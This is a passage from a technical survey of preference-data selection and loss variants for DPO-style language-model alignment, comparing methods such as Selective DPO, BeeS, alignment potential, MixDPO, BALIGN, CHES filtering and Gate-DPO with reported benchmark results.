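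Deng et al. and Cho et al. report identical AlpacaEval 2 results, to the decimal, for five baselines (DPO, IPO, KTO, CPO and SimPO) in the three settings their papers share. Separate training runs would not agree this closely, so at least one team must have reused published results. The new method and its baselines can therefore differ in software, hardware and evaluation details.

These details can matter more than the loss. With the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 22.0% in the paper by Deng and colleagues and 30.7% in the one by Yuan and colleagues. That 8.7-point gap is larger than either new method's lead over SimPO. Sun and colleagues warn that even the version of the AlpacaEval software affects the scores. Results also vary with the random seed. When Cho and colleagues repeated training on Mistral-7B with three more seeds, GAPO averaged 34.5% with a standard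 deviation of 0.7 points, and SimPO averaged 31.4% with a standard deviation of 1.4. These repetitions make GAPO's 3.1-point lead more convincing than most in this group.

Extra models can also improve the data or the reference. HyPO's full version benefits from earlier training with SimPO, and MADPO's reward model can remove doubtful pairs. The reward model that labels the data may have an even larger effect. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, both Deng and colleagues and Sun and colleagues generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and paired the best with the worst. Deng and colleagues ranked the responses with a reward model called PairRM, while Sun and colleagues used a stronger one, ArmoRM. SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 44.7% with PairRM's labels and 54.3% with ArmoRM's, though the two groups also used different search ranges, so the labels may not explain the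 whole difference. Better labels would still make it safer to emphasise misranked pairs, because more of the model's disagreements with the data would be its own mistakes rather than errors in the labels.

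## Experiments that train only on easy or only on hard pairs

Giving pairs new weights or target margins changes both the total size of the gradient and the margin at which a pair stops contributing, so a higher score can have more than one cause. Removing pairs from the dataset is a cleaner test because the loss, β and the target margin stay the same for every remaining pair. It is also more drastic, because a removed pair never contributes, whereas a pair with zero hinge weight can become active again if its margin shrinks.

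A smaller dataset usually means fewer updates, which can change the result even if the choice of pairs makes no difference. To show that selection helps, an experiment should therefore find that the selected subset beats both the full dataset and a random subset of the same size.

### Selective DPO

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some preference pairs are too difficult for a given model and that training on them makes it worse. To measure difficulty, they split the dataset randomly into halves, train a model with DPO on each half, and compute each model's DPO loss on the other half. They do this for three different splits and average the three losses for each pair. Selective DPO then trains the starting model on the pairs with the lowest average loss, from easiest to hardest.

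The DPO loss depends only on z and falls as z grows, so for a single model, ranking pairs by held-out loss is the same as ranking them by model margin in reverse order. A loss of 0.69 means the model scores the two responses equally. A higher loss means a model trained on other pairs from the same dataset scores the rejected response above the chosen one.

The ranking would be of little use if it changed with every training run. Gao and colleagues followed 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback through 40 runs, ten for each of four models, with varying training data and random seeds. For each pair, they recorded the step after which its margin stayed above 0.4. The runs learned the pairs in much the same order. Within each model, a pair's average step correlated with its average held-out loss at 0.92 to 0.93. Difficulty in this sense is a stable property of a pair, but we can't infer its cause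 from this stability. All the runs drew on the same dataset, so a pair that contradicts the rest of the data would be learned late every time, however capable the model.

For the main comparison, Gao and colleagues used fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained each model in three ways: on pairs in random order, on pairs sorted from easy to difficult, and on only the easiest pairs in random order. The easy subset was half of the pairs when the dataset was UltraFeedback, and 60% when it was a cleaner Argilla dataset of about 7,000 pairs. They then used the reward model ArmoRM to compare the models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts.

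With both datasets, all four models did better when trained only on the easy pairs. In the sorted runs, performance declined once training reached the hard pairs. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so leaving out the hard pairs mattered more than the order. The researchers tuned the learning rate for the random-order runs and reused it for the others, which if anything favoured the random-order runs. They also tested checkpoints throughout training, so the random-order runs roughly control for the number of updates.

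The next table compares Selective DPO, which uses half of UltraFeedback, with DPO and SimPO, which use all of it.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 12.5% | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 20.8% | 21.5% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 15.5% | 18.2% | 15.9% |
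| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 20.3% | 22.0% | 23.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO | 25.3% | 24.9% | 24.1% |

Gao and colleagues report gains of 9 to 16 points in raw win rate. Correcting for length shrinks these gains to 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama, so longer answers probably account for a quarter to a third of the improvement. The researchers acknowledge that their method favours longer responses.

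AlpacaEval 2 is also not an independent test of Selective DPO, because Gao and colleagues chose to keep half of UltraFeedback after seeing how performance on the same 805 prompts changed during training. They also suggest using AlpacaEval 2 to tune this share. On Arena-Hard, which has different prompts, Selective DPO beat DPO by 6.6 and 8.2 points, but it beat SimPO by only 0.4 and 0.7 points.

The DPO scores in the table come from the SimPO paper, not from new runs. In their HyPO experiments, Yuan and colleagues reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.3% with plain DPO on a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, almost the same as Selective DPO's 24.9%. The comparison of easy and difficult pairs, run within one laboratory, is therefore better evidence for filtering than the benchmark table.

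### Limited capacity or bad data

Gao and colleagues attribute the harm to limited capacity, which implies that a larger model should be able to use more of the difficult pairs. They tested this on the Argilla data with three sizes of Qwen-2.5 and ten runs per size, fitting a curve to estimate the best share of the data to include. The estimated share rose with model size, as the capacity explanation predicts, from 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters to 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. Ranking the pairs with the 3-billion-parameter model also helped the 7-billion-parameter one, though slightly less than using the larger model's own ranking.

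Wrong labels could also explain the drop in performance. To test this, the researchers reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs and trained Mistral again, but performance did not recover. Mixing random pairs into the sorted batches and changing the learning rate did not help either.

The reversal test is good evidence against the idea that most of the difficult pairs are mislabelled, but a damaging minority of errors could still be present. If 30% of the labels in that group were wrong, reversing all of them would leave 70% wrong. UltraFeedback also has more known labelling errors than the Argilla data, and it had a larger drop on difficult pairs.

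The researchers got stronger evidence from a more selective correction on UltraFeedback, in which they reversed only the labels that ArmoRM identified as wrong. DPO's length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama, so errors that ArmoRM can detect explain little of Selective DPO's gain.

The printed examples from the Argilla data suggest that the difficult group is mixed. In the easiest pairs, the chosen response is sensible and the rejected one is full of giggling and bouncing. Pairs near the 60% mark, where performance begins to decline, have correct labels but require more skill. In one, the chosen response gives the correct sum of two very large numbers and the rejected response gives a wrong sum. Another asks for a translation from Japanese into Filipino.

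The hardest pairs reverse the pattern of the easiest ones. One prompt asks whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets follows from a short text. The rejected response is "Yes", while the chosen response talks enthusiastically about passports and never picks an option. Gao and colleagues show three of the hardest examples and consider two of them mislabelled. A model could plausibly fail at the sum because it lacks capacity, but that isn't a plausible reason for it to prefer "Yes" to the response about passports.

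Removing the middle group lowered scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Mistral scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. The Selective DPO score rose to 28.6% when the researchers kept 60% of the data instead of 50%. Part of Mistral's loss was due to formatting, because the model often gave correct answers in conversational prose when the test required a fixed layout. The filter had also removed many mathematical pairs. The other three models scored between 0.8 and 6.1 points lower with Selective DPO than with DPO.

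### Keeping the smallest implicit reward gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend training on hard pairs instead. They score every pair with a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO and keep the 10% with the smallest implicit reward gap, another name for the model margin. They rank by the signed gap, so the pairs that this model misranks most strongly come first.

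Qi and colleagues keep the pairs with the highest DPO loss under their selector, while Gao and colleagues discard the pairs with the highest DPO loss under theirs. They use essentially the same formula, but the models that supply the margins differ. Gao and colleagues train theirs on other pairs from the same dataset, so a high loss marks a pair whose label is hard to predict from the rest of the data. With an outside selector, a high loss marks a pair whose label conflicts with what that model learned from other data.

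Qi and colleagues argue for small gaps because the logistic weight is ½ at z = 0 and shrinks as z grows. Their argument sets negative gaps aside as undesirable, although their procedure selects them first. Another problem is that the weight in an update depends on the margin of the model being trained, not the selector's margin, so all pairs still start with equal weight.

They tested the method by training the Tülu 3 project's fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

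| Dataset | Smallest gaps, 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92% | 16.58% | 17.84% |
| Skywork | 20.56% | 19.60% | 18.13% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41% | 17.53% | 18.44% |
| RLHFlow | 19.85% | 18.57% | 18.74% |

The selected pairs beat the random ones on every dataset, by 1.1 points on average. Each difference is within the sampling error for 805 prompts, but chance is less likely to explain a gain on all four datasets. On Skywork, training on the random tenth beat training on the full dataset by 1.5 points, so using fewer pairs could account for more than half of the method's 2.4-point lead over full training there.

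With reward models, the selected pairs again beat random ones, by 1.3 to 4.0 points on RewardBench, but the full data did better than the selected pairs in three cases out of four. On SHP, accuracy was 62.8% with the lowest 5% of pairs, 70.6% with the lowest 10%, 71.1% with the lowest 15% and 70.1% with all of them. A shortage of data is an unlikely reason for the poor result at 5%, because SHP has 385,000 pairs and 5% is about 19,000, three times as many as the tenth of UltraFeedback that gave 73.3%. The most strongly misranked pairs seem to be bad training data by themselves, though adding the next 5% was enough to match the full data.

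Qi and colleagues also report beating a baseline called SDPO, for which they cite Gao and colleagues, but this comparison is weak evidence about Selective DPO. Selective DPO ranks pairs by held-out loss, whereas Qi and colleagues describe SDPO as choosing pairs with large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty. They also kept 10% of the data instead of 50%, and Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too small a share of the easiest pairs hurts.

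### Easy, close and misranked pairs compared directly

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on 2,000 pairs at a time, choosing either those with the largest positive margins, those with margins near zero, or those with the most negative margins. They took the external margin from a strong reward model and the implicit margin from a small language model after DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the same dataset. The table gives win rates with GPT-4 as the judge.

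| Pairs used | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50% | 84.25% | 82.86% |
| External margin, most positive | 66.25% | 82.25% | 91.18% |
| External margin, near zero | 42.00% | 76.50% | 73.29% |
| External margin, most negative | 22.00% | 69.75% | 25.84% |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.75% | 92.25% | 89.81% |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.00% | 81.25% | 77.14% |
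| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.75% | 32.00% | 37.02% |
| Both margins combined (BeeS) | 83.25% | 90.25% | 91.68% |
| All pairs | 36.75% | 92.00% | 80.99% |

Pairs with margins near zero did worse than random pairs in all six cases, and pairs with the most negative margins did worst in all six. Pairs with the most positive margins beat random ones in four cases. But on summaries, the pairs with the largest implicit margins did much worse than random ones, so easy pairs are not always better for training. The random subset also beat the full dataset on summaries by almost 10 points, which again shows why comparisons need to control for dataset size.

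These results are hard to reconcile with those of Qi and colleagues, who also start from the most negative implicit margins. The selectors differed, and selection size may also explain some of the conflict, since 2,000 pairs is at most about 5% of each dataset, which is more extreme than 10%. The collapse on the lowest 5% of SHP fits the selection-size explanation, but it doesn't show why the lowest 10% beat random pairs elsewhere.

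The training curves also count against the idea that strongly misranked pairs exceed the model's capacity. When Deng and colleagues trained only on the most negative pairs, the loss fell as quickly as it did on the most positive ones. The loss on pairs near zero stayed high. The model fit the misranked pairs easily, and its answers got worse because it learned the preferences in them. Such pairs can have a high held-out loss because the rest of the dataset has the opposite preferences.

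### BeeS

The external and implicit margins were only weakly correlated. Many pairs with a large implicit margin had a strongly negative external margin, and the reverse was also common. BeeS, short for Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection, favours pairs on which the sources agree. It converts each margin to a probability p that the label is correct. Margins at or below a lower limit L become 0, those at or above an upper limit U become 1, and the probability rises in a straight line in between. For two sources, the combined probability is

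P = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)).

The formula assumes that the sources' errors are independent given the true preference. Two models that both favour long answers would violate this assumption, and BeeS would then be too confident about long chosen responses.

How strictly BeeS treats a close pair depends on L. Suppose one source gives p = 0.9 and the other scores the two responses as equal. If L is 0, the second probability and the combined value are both 0. If L and U are equally far from zero, the second probability is 0.5 and the combined value stays at 0.9. BeeS keeps only the pairs with the highest combined values, so it usually drops a pair with one close score in favor of pairs that are clear on both measures.

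Training on 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs selected by BeeS, a tenth of the data, gave higher length-controlled win rates than training on the full dataset. The lead was 1.4 to 4.1 points across four settings (two Llama-3-8B models, each with two versions of the data). BeeS's lead over the better of the two single margins was smaller, at 0.2 to 1.3 points. The external margin did better on one version of the data and the implicit margin on the other, so the main advantage of combining them is not having to know in advance which will work better.

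Training on the selected pairs also gave better results than training on the full dataset with IPO, KTO and SLiC, which suggests that the benefit does not depend on the logistic loss. With DPO, β made a large difference. At β = 0.01, about 3,000 selected pairs gave results comparable to those of the full dataset, which was 20 times as large. Deng and colleagues attribute this to slower saturation. With a small β, easy pairs can keep contributing to the updates after the model has learned to rank them. For example, a pair with a lead of 50 units of log-probability has a weight of 0.38 at β = 0.01 but only 0.007 at β = 0.1.

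The gain from selection varied across models. BeeS beat full training by 8.0 points on Mistral-7B, 6.5 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.2 on Qwen-2.5-14B, although the raw win rate of the largest model rose by 2.9 points. This fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that larger models can use more of the data, but a single 14B model is weak evidence.

### Alignment potential

The rating gap and the model margin often give conflicting advice. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, note that earlier work had reported gains from choosing large reward gaps and also from choosing small model margins. They combine the two. In the theory behind DPO, the best model's margin equals the difference in reward, so the distance still to go is the reward gap minus the current margin. Their measure, alignment potential, is

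|r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)| − |z|,

where r comes from a separate reward model. Before training, every DPO margin is zero, so they compute z from SimPO's average log-probability per token. The value of β then affects which pairs they select. A very small β makes the ranking depend almost entirely on the reward gap, while a very large one makes it depend on the model margin.

The score uses absolute values to handle label errors. In one pair from the SimPO data, the reward model scored the chosen response 6.2 points higher, while the language model favoured the rejected response by 5.5. The rejected response was correct. Without absolute values, the pair's score would be 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and the mislabelled pair would go to the top of the list. With absolute values, the score is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Pairs chosen with absolute values also agreed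 more often with GPT-4's judgments.

The drawback of this protection is that a correctly labelled pair with the same numbers would also score 0.7. Selecting by alignment potential therefore excludes pairs that the model confidently misranks, whether or not the label is right, and keeps pairs on which the model is undecided.

Huang and colleagues used SimPO to train Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000. These models scored 2.5 and 6.2 points higher, respectively, in length-controlled win rate than the same models trained on a random 40%, and 4.7 and 7.1 points higher on Arena-Hard. Selecting pairs by reward gap or model margin alone also helped, but less. Because the two subsets are the same size, this comparison is better controlled than one with the full dataset.

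They also prove that always training on the pair furthest from its target takes less than half as many steps as training on random pairs. The proof assumes exact preference probabilities and a separate parameter for every response, and it uses the distance to the target without the correction for label errors. Like the maximum-margin argument, it supports training on hard pairs when the labels can be trusted.

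### Four pairs under four selection rules

In the following example, the rating gap and the model margin are on the same scale, where 4 is large and 0.3 is small.

| | Model margin of 4 | Model margin of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating gap of 4 | A: a sensible answer against a giggling one | B: a correct sum against a wrong one |
| Rating gap of 0.3 | C: two good answers, the chosen one much longer | D: two paraphrases of the same advice |

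Pair C's ratings are nearly equal, but its model margin is large because the model has learned to score long answers higher. The next table shows which pairs each method prioritizes, using L = 0 and U = 5 for BeeS.

| Method | Basis for selection | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Selective DPO | Low held-out loss | A and C |
| Smallest implicit gap | Small model margin | B and D |
| BeeS | Combined probability: A 0.94, B 0.20, C 0.20, D 0.004 | A |
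| Alignment potential | Gap minus margin: A 0, B 3.7, C −3.7, D 0 | B |

Selective DPO and selection by smallest implicit gap keep pairs from opposite columns. BeeS and alignment potential both improve on random selection in their own experiments, though one prefers pairs in A and the other pairs in B. Pairs in both A and B have a large rating gap, so that gap may account for much of both methods' success, and the model margin for less.

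A pair can also have a large rating gap and a margin of −4. Ranking by the smallest implicit gap puts this pair first, while Selective DPO and BeeS discard it. Alignment potential gives it a score of 0, the same as pair A. Keeping the pair is best if its label is right and worst if its label is wrong, and neither the rating gap nor the margin is enough to tell which.

The table simplifies the experiments by giving each pair a single model margin. In the experiments, the margin comes from models trained on held-out data, an outside selector, a small pilot model or the untrained starting model, depending on the method, so the same pair could be in different columns for different methods.

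### Imitating the chosen response in close pairs

Pang and colleagues took three samples of 5,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback, with large, medium and small rating gaps, and trained Llama-3-8B on each with DPO. As the gap narrowed, both AlpacaEval 2 win rates fell, the training loss fell more slowly, and the model separated the chosen and rejected responses less. The samples were the same size, so the number of updates can't explain the difference. Close pairs may still be useful under a different loss.

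MixDPO separates pairs using a threshold rating gap of 0.5 points. About 12% of the dataset (7,387 pairs) falls below it. The method first trains on the other pairs with DPO, from the largest gap to the smallest. It then uses the close pairs for ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. In the four-pair example, A and B would be used for DPO, and C and D for fine-tuning. The method switches partly to avoid likelihood displacement.

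Adding the imitation stage gave better results than discarding the close pairs. Pang and colleagues report that MixDPO also outperformed DPO and several variants, especially in length-controlled win rate. They conclude that small-margin pairs still contain useful supervision. The result supports the claim that the chosen responses are useful text to imitate, but not that the preference labels are useful, because the imitation loss does not use the comparison. If two responses have nearly equal ratings, imitating the rejected one might help almost as much. Comparing imitation of the chosen responses with imitation of the rejected ones would show whether the labels on close pairs have any value.

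### The quality of the chosen response

The experiments with rating gaps also vary the quality of the responses. On a scale from 1 to 10, a gap of 6 requires a chosen response rated at least 7 and a rejected response rated at most 4. With a gap of 0.5, the chosen response can be rated as low as 1.5. Selecting large gaps therefore removes poor chosen responses as well as close comparisons.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen response and relatively little on the quality of the rejected one. If so, some of the benefit of "easy" pairs comes from their better chosen responses rather than from their difficulty. This would also help explain why imitating chosen responses can still improve a model after DPO.

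Experiments by Cai and colleagues and by Pukdee and colleagues showed that the rejected response still matters in some settings. Sampling existing pairs by rating gap changes the chosen and rejected responses together, so it doesn't separate their effects. An experiment could separate them by pairing each chosen response with rejected responses of different quality, then pairing each rejected response with chosen responses of different quality.

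### Selecting pairs to protect other abilities

Training on a subset of pairs can improve a model's chat answers but damage its other abilities, as the GSM8K scores of Selective DPO showed. Researchers call this loss of general ability during preference training the alignment tax. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) introduces BALIGN, a method intended to reduce this loss. It computes a risk score for each pair from three features and removes the pairs with the highest scores.

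One feature is the difference between the two responses' average log-probability per token under the reference model. BALIGN favours pairs where this difference is small in either direction. If it is large and positive, the model already prefers the chosen response and has little to learn. If it is large and negative, training has to overturn an established preference, which requires large parameter changes. BALIGN also penalises pairs with large differences in length and pairs whose vocabulary is similar to that of a collection of general tasks such as mathematics and code.

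Kim and colleagues tested each feature separately by dividing the preference data into buckets of increasing risk and training on each bucket. They measured forgetting as the fall in average score on general benchmarks, and the gain from preference training as the rise in ranking accuracy on held-out pairs. The table lists forgetting, then the gain, for the four lowest-risk buckets.

| Bucket | Reference margin | Length difference | Similar vocabulary |
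|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 / 3.33 | 0.38 / 3.20 | 0.95 / 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 / 3.46 | 0.82 / 2.95 | 1.43 / 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 / 4.02 | 1.77 / 2.26 | 0.73 / 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 / 3.33 | 1.35 / 3.20 | 0.84 / 2.61 |

Forgetting rose steadily with the size of the reference margin, while the gain in ranking accuracy showed no clear trend. Pairs with a small margin under the starting model therefore seem to preserve its abilities better, without reducing the gain in ranking accuracy. Greater vocabulary similarity was associated with smaller gains but not with more forgetting, which supports selecting pairs by vocabulary more for improving preference learning than for protecting other abilities.

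Kim and colleagues report that BALIGN, with all three features combined, preserved general abilities and kept the gains from preference training. Choosing closer pairs has a clear rationale in this case. However, they measure the gain by ranking accuracy, and the earlier comparison of sampling methods for adaptive margins showed that a model can rank more pairs correctly and still write worse answers.

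### Length and label errors

Difficulty also varies with length. Kim and colleagues split the DPO lead h into two parts. Let a_c and a_r be the average log-ratio per token of the chosen and rejected responses, and n_c and n_r their lengths. Then

h = ½(a_c + a_r)(n_c − n_r) + ½(n_c + n_r)(a_c − a_r).

A pair's lead, meaning the chosen response's total log-ratio minus the rejected one's, depends on the difference in length as well as the difference in average log-ratio per token. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and both have an average log-ratio of 0.02. The lead is then 300 × 0.02 − 100 × 0.02 = 4, all of it due to length. The pair looks easier than it would if the responses were equally long, even though the model has not learned to prefer the chosen response's wording.

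Qi and colleagues tested how much of the gain in their reward-model experiment could be explained by length alone. Training on a random tenth of the Skywork pairs gave 71.9% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for the longest tenth and 75.9% for the tenth with the smallest implicit gaps. Length could account for about a quarter of the gain over random selection. Correcting each gap for length before selection lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 74.2%, which suggests that longer responses contributed to the method's success.

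In Gao and colleagues' data, pairs with high held-out loss also tended to have longer responses and more negative reward-model margins. The distributions overlapped too much for either feature to substitute well for held-out loss. But even moderate differences can affect a model trained on thousands of such pairs, particularly when the judge favours long answers.

The repeat-judgment test and the ten-reward-model experiment showed that labels are also less reliable on hard pairs, meaning those with small rating gaps or large negative margins. A subset filtered to keep easy pairs is therefore likely to have cleaner labels than a random subset of the same size, and often has higher-quality chosen responses. Matching the subsets on the chosen response's rating, the lengths of both responses and independently checked labels would isolate the effect of difficulty, but none of these comparisons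 matched all three.

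## Measurements of instability inside training runs

When training on a subset of pairs produces a worse model, the final score doesn't show why. The labels may have been wrong, the chosen responses may have lost probability, or the model may have started writing longer answers. Some studies record these quantities during training. They need the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses, because the gap between them can grow even while the chosen response becomes less likely, a problem called likelihood displacement.

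### Where the lost probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

They began with one-word answers to a single prompt, which contains a statement and asks whether the model would say it. They fine-tuned each model on such answers, then trained it on the one prompt for 100 DPO steps. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

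The effect on OLMo-1B was temporary. After 5 steps, "Yes" had one of the three largest gains in all eight stable runs, averaging 0.40. By step 25 it had dropped out of the top three and a variant of "no" had gained 0.90, a reversal that a test at the end of training would not have shown.

A word with the opposite meaning can gain because a DPO step moves the model's hidden state in the direction of the preferred answer's output vector minus the rejected answer's. Suppose these vectors have two coordinates, the first of which measures negation: (1, 1) for "No", (2, 0) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes". If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is (−1, 1), which points away from negation. Its inner product is 0 with "No", −2 with "Never" and 2 with "Yes", so "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but "Yes" gains on both.

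### A similarity score for pairs

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let H_c be the sum of the model's final hidden states over the tokens of the chosen response, and H_r the same sum for the rejected one. Then

CHES = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖².

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The score has the same form as the gradient-entanglement condition but uses hidden states instead of gradients, so computing it requires only a forward pass.

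To test the score, they used it to rank pairs from UltraFeedback, then trained models on groups of 512 pairs taken from the bottom, the quartiles and the top of the ranking. In all three models, the log-probability of the chosen response fell more (or rose less) with each step up the ranking. It rose on the lowest-scoring pairs and fell sharply on the highest-scoring ones. The groups were equal in size, so the number of updates can't explain the pattern.

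Ranking pairs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. The sentiment experiment showed that pairs differing in a single word can cause displacement, but few pairs in an ordinary chat dataset are that close.

CHES also depends on response length. If every inner product between hidden states were 1, a pair with 50 chosen and 100 rejected tokens would score 50 × 100 − 50² = 2,500. Swapping the lengths would give −5,000. More than 99% of these inner products are positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so filtering by the raw score would favour pairs with long chosen responses. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalised version for filtering.

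### A fall in refusals

In the filtering experiment, which concerned safety training, Razin and colleagues took 435 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model marked refusals as better than compliance, and a reward model broke ties. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs.

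DPO on these pairs made the models comply with some requests that they had refused before training. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on test prompts. The chosen responses lost log-probability during these runs.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall and raised the refusal rate. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one compliant response. Training on all the pairs with an added imitation term also prevented the fall, but raised the refusal rate less. Razin and colleagues had chosen the strength of that term to give the highest refusal rate on the training prompts, so the comparison did not disadvantage it.

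With 85% of the prompts used for training, the filtered set of 5% contained about 18 pairs. One pass at a batch size of 32 is a single update, compared with about a dozen on the full set. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Fewer updates could therefore account for part of the protection, and the experiment had no random subset of the same size to test this.

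Another run makes this explanation less likely. Razin and colleagues trained on the same prompts with one refusal and one compliant response for each, written by various models and labelled by people. The chosen responses gained probability and refusals did not fall, although this run used all the training prompts. But its learning rate was a fifth as high for both models, so it isn't a perfect control either.

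### DPO-Positive

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the loss instead of the data. It uses a hinge to penalise any fall in the chosen response below its reference probability. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, give the loss in this form, where s_c and s_r are the DPO scores of the two responses:

−log σ( s_c − s_r − λ max(0, −s_c) ).

This hinge depends only on the chosen response, unlike the one in SLiC. Since s_c is β log(π_θ/π_ref), the penalty is zero when the policy makes the chosen response at least as likely as the reference model does. Below that point, the weight on the chosen response's gradient is 1 + λ times the weight on the rejected one's. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues used values of λ from 5 to 500.

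Suppose the chosen log-probability has fallen from −60 to −65 and the rejected one from −50 to −70. With β = 0.1, the scores are −0.5 and −2. The chosen response leads by 1.5, so DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.18. With λ = 5, the penalty is 2.5, which lowers the quantity inside the logistic function to −1 and raises the weight to 0.73. The chosen response's gradient is also multiplied by 6, so its coefficient is 24 times as large as under DPO.

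The penalty can also raise the probability of the rejected response. In the earlier gradient entanglement example, the squared gradient lengths were 1 and 4 and the inner product was 1.6. With λ = 5 and the penalty active, the chosen log-probability changes by 6 − 1.6 = 4.4 and the rejected one by 9.6 − 4 = 5.6, in units of the step size. Both rise, but the rejected one rises more, so the chosen response's lead shrinks. Once the chosen response is back at its reference probability, the penalty vanishes and the ordinary DPO update pushes it down again. In this example, the hinge would hold the chosen response near its starting probability without raising it further.

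Cho, Oh and colleagues object that the model can still lower this loss by making the rejected response less and less likely. In the numerical example, a further fall of 25 units in the rejected log-probability would cancel the penalty of 2.5. They are right that the hinge sets no firm floor, though at λ = 50 the rejected log-probability would have to fall by 250 units. Their claim that the penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen response's probability approaches zero fits their plots, where the reference probability is 0.4. But long responses have probabilities near zero from the start, and the penalty grows in proportion to the fall in log-probability.

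An ordinary imitation term is always active, so the chosen response's gradient has the coefficient βσ(−z) + α, where α is the strength of imitation. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, imitation contributes 20 times as much as DPO at the start and about 210 times as much at z = 3. The chosen log-probability can therefore look reassuring because the run has become mostly imitation.

### Gate-DPO

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weaken the rejected response's part of the update once that response has become very unlikely. Let r_c and r_r be the log-ratios of the two responses to the reference model. The loss is

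−log σ( β(r_c − g r_r) ), with g = σ(50(p − τ)).

Here p summarises the probabilities of the rejected response's tokens. One version uses their geometric mean with τ = 0.10, and the other uses their 10th percentile with τ = 0.005. Training treats g as a constant at each step, so g multiplies the rejected gradient directly.

The table gives average changes in log-probability after training Pythia-410M on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The last column covers unrelated or scrambled text, which no method used in training.

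| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Lead | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 | −27.55 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | 8.48 | −7.82 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +1.17 | −7.31 | 8.48 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | +1.30 | −7.60 | 8.90 | −3.86 |

DPO produced the largest lead for the chosen response over the rejected one, but both responses lost probability. Unrelated text lost even more, while the model's own most likely output gained 5.85 units. IPO and the first version of Gate-DPO ended with the same lead, but the chosen response's probability fell under IPO and rose under Gate-DPO. These two runs would look the same in a log that recorded only the lead.

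IPO's squared loss sets a finite target for the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, without a gate or an imitation term. Replacing DPO with IPO reduced the chosen response's fall by about 11 units, and Gate-DPO reduced it by about 2 more. Limiting the lead may provide most of the protection in this setting, though IPO also scales its gradients differently. Extra fine-tuning before DPO did not help, as the chosen response still fell by 12.2 units.

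The gate also delays saturation. Because g shrinks the rejected term inside the logistic function, it reduces the lead used in the loss, and the pair keeps more weight. For a pair with DPO's average changes from the table and β = 0.1, the weight is 0.19 without a gate. The percentile gate can't fall below about 0.44, and at that value the weight is 0.51. The rejected gradient then has a coefficient of 0.51 × 0.44 = 0.22, slightly more than DPO's 0.19. The percentile gate therefore changes the balance between the two responses but doesn't necessarily weaken the rejected gradient. The geometric-mean gate can fall to 0.007, which almost removes that gradient.

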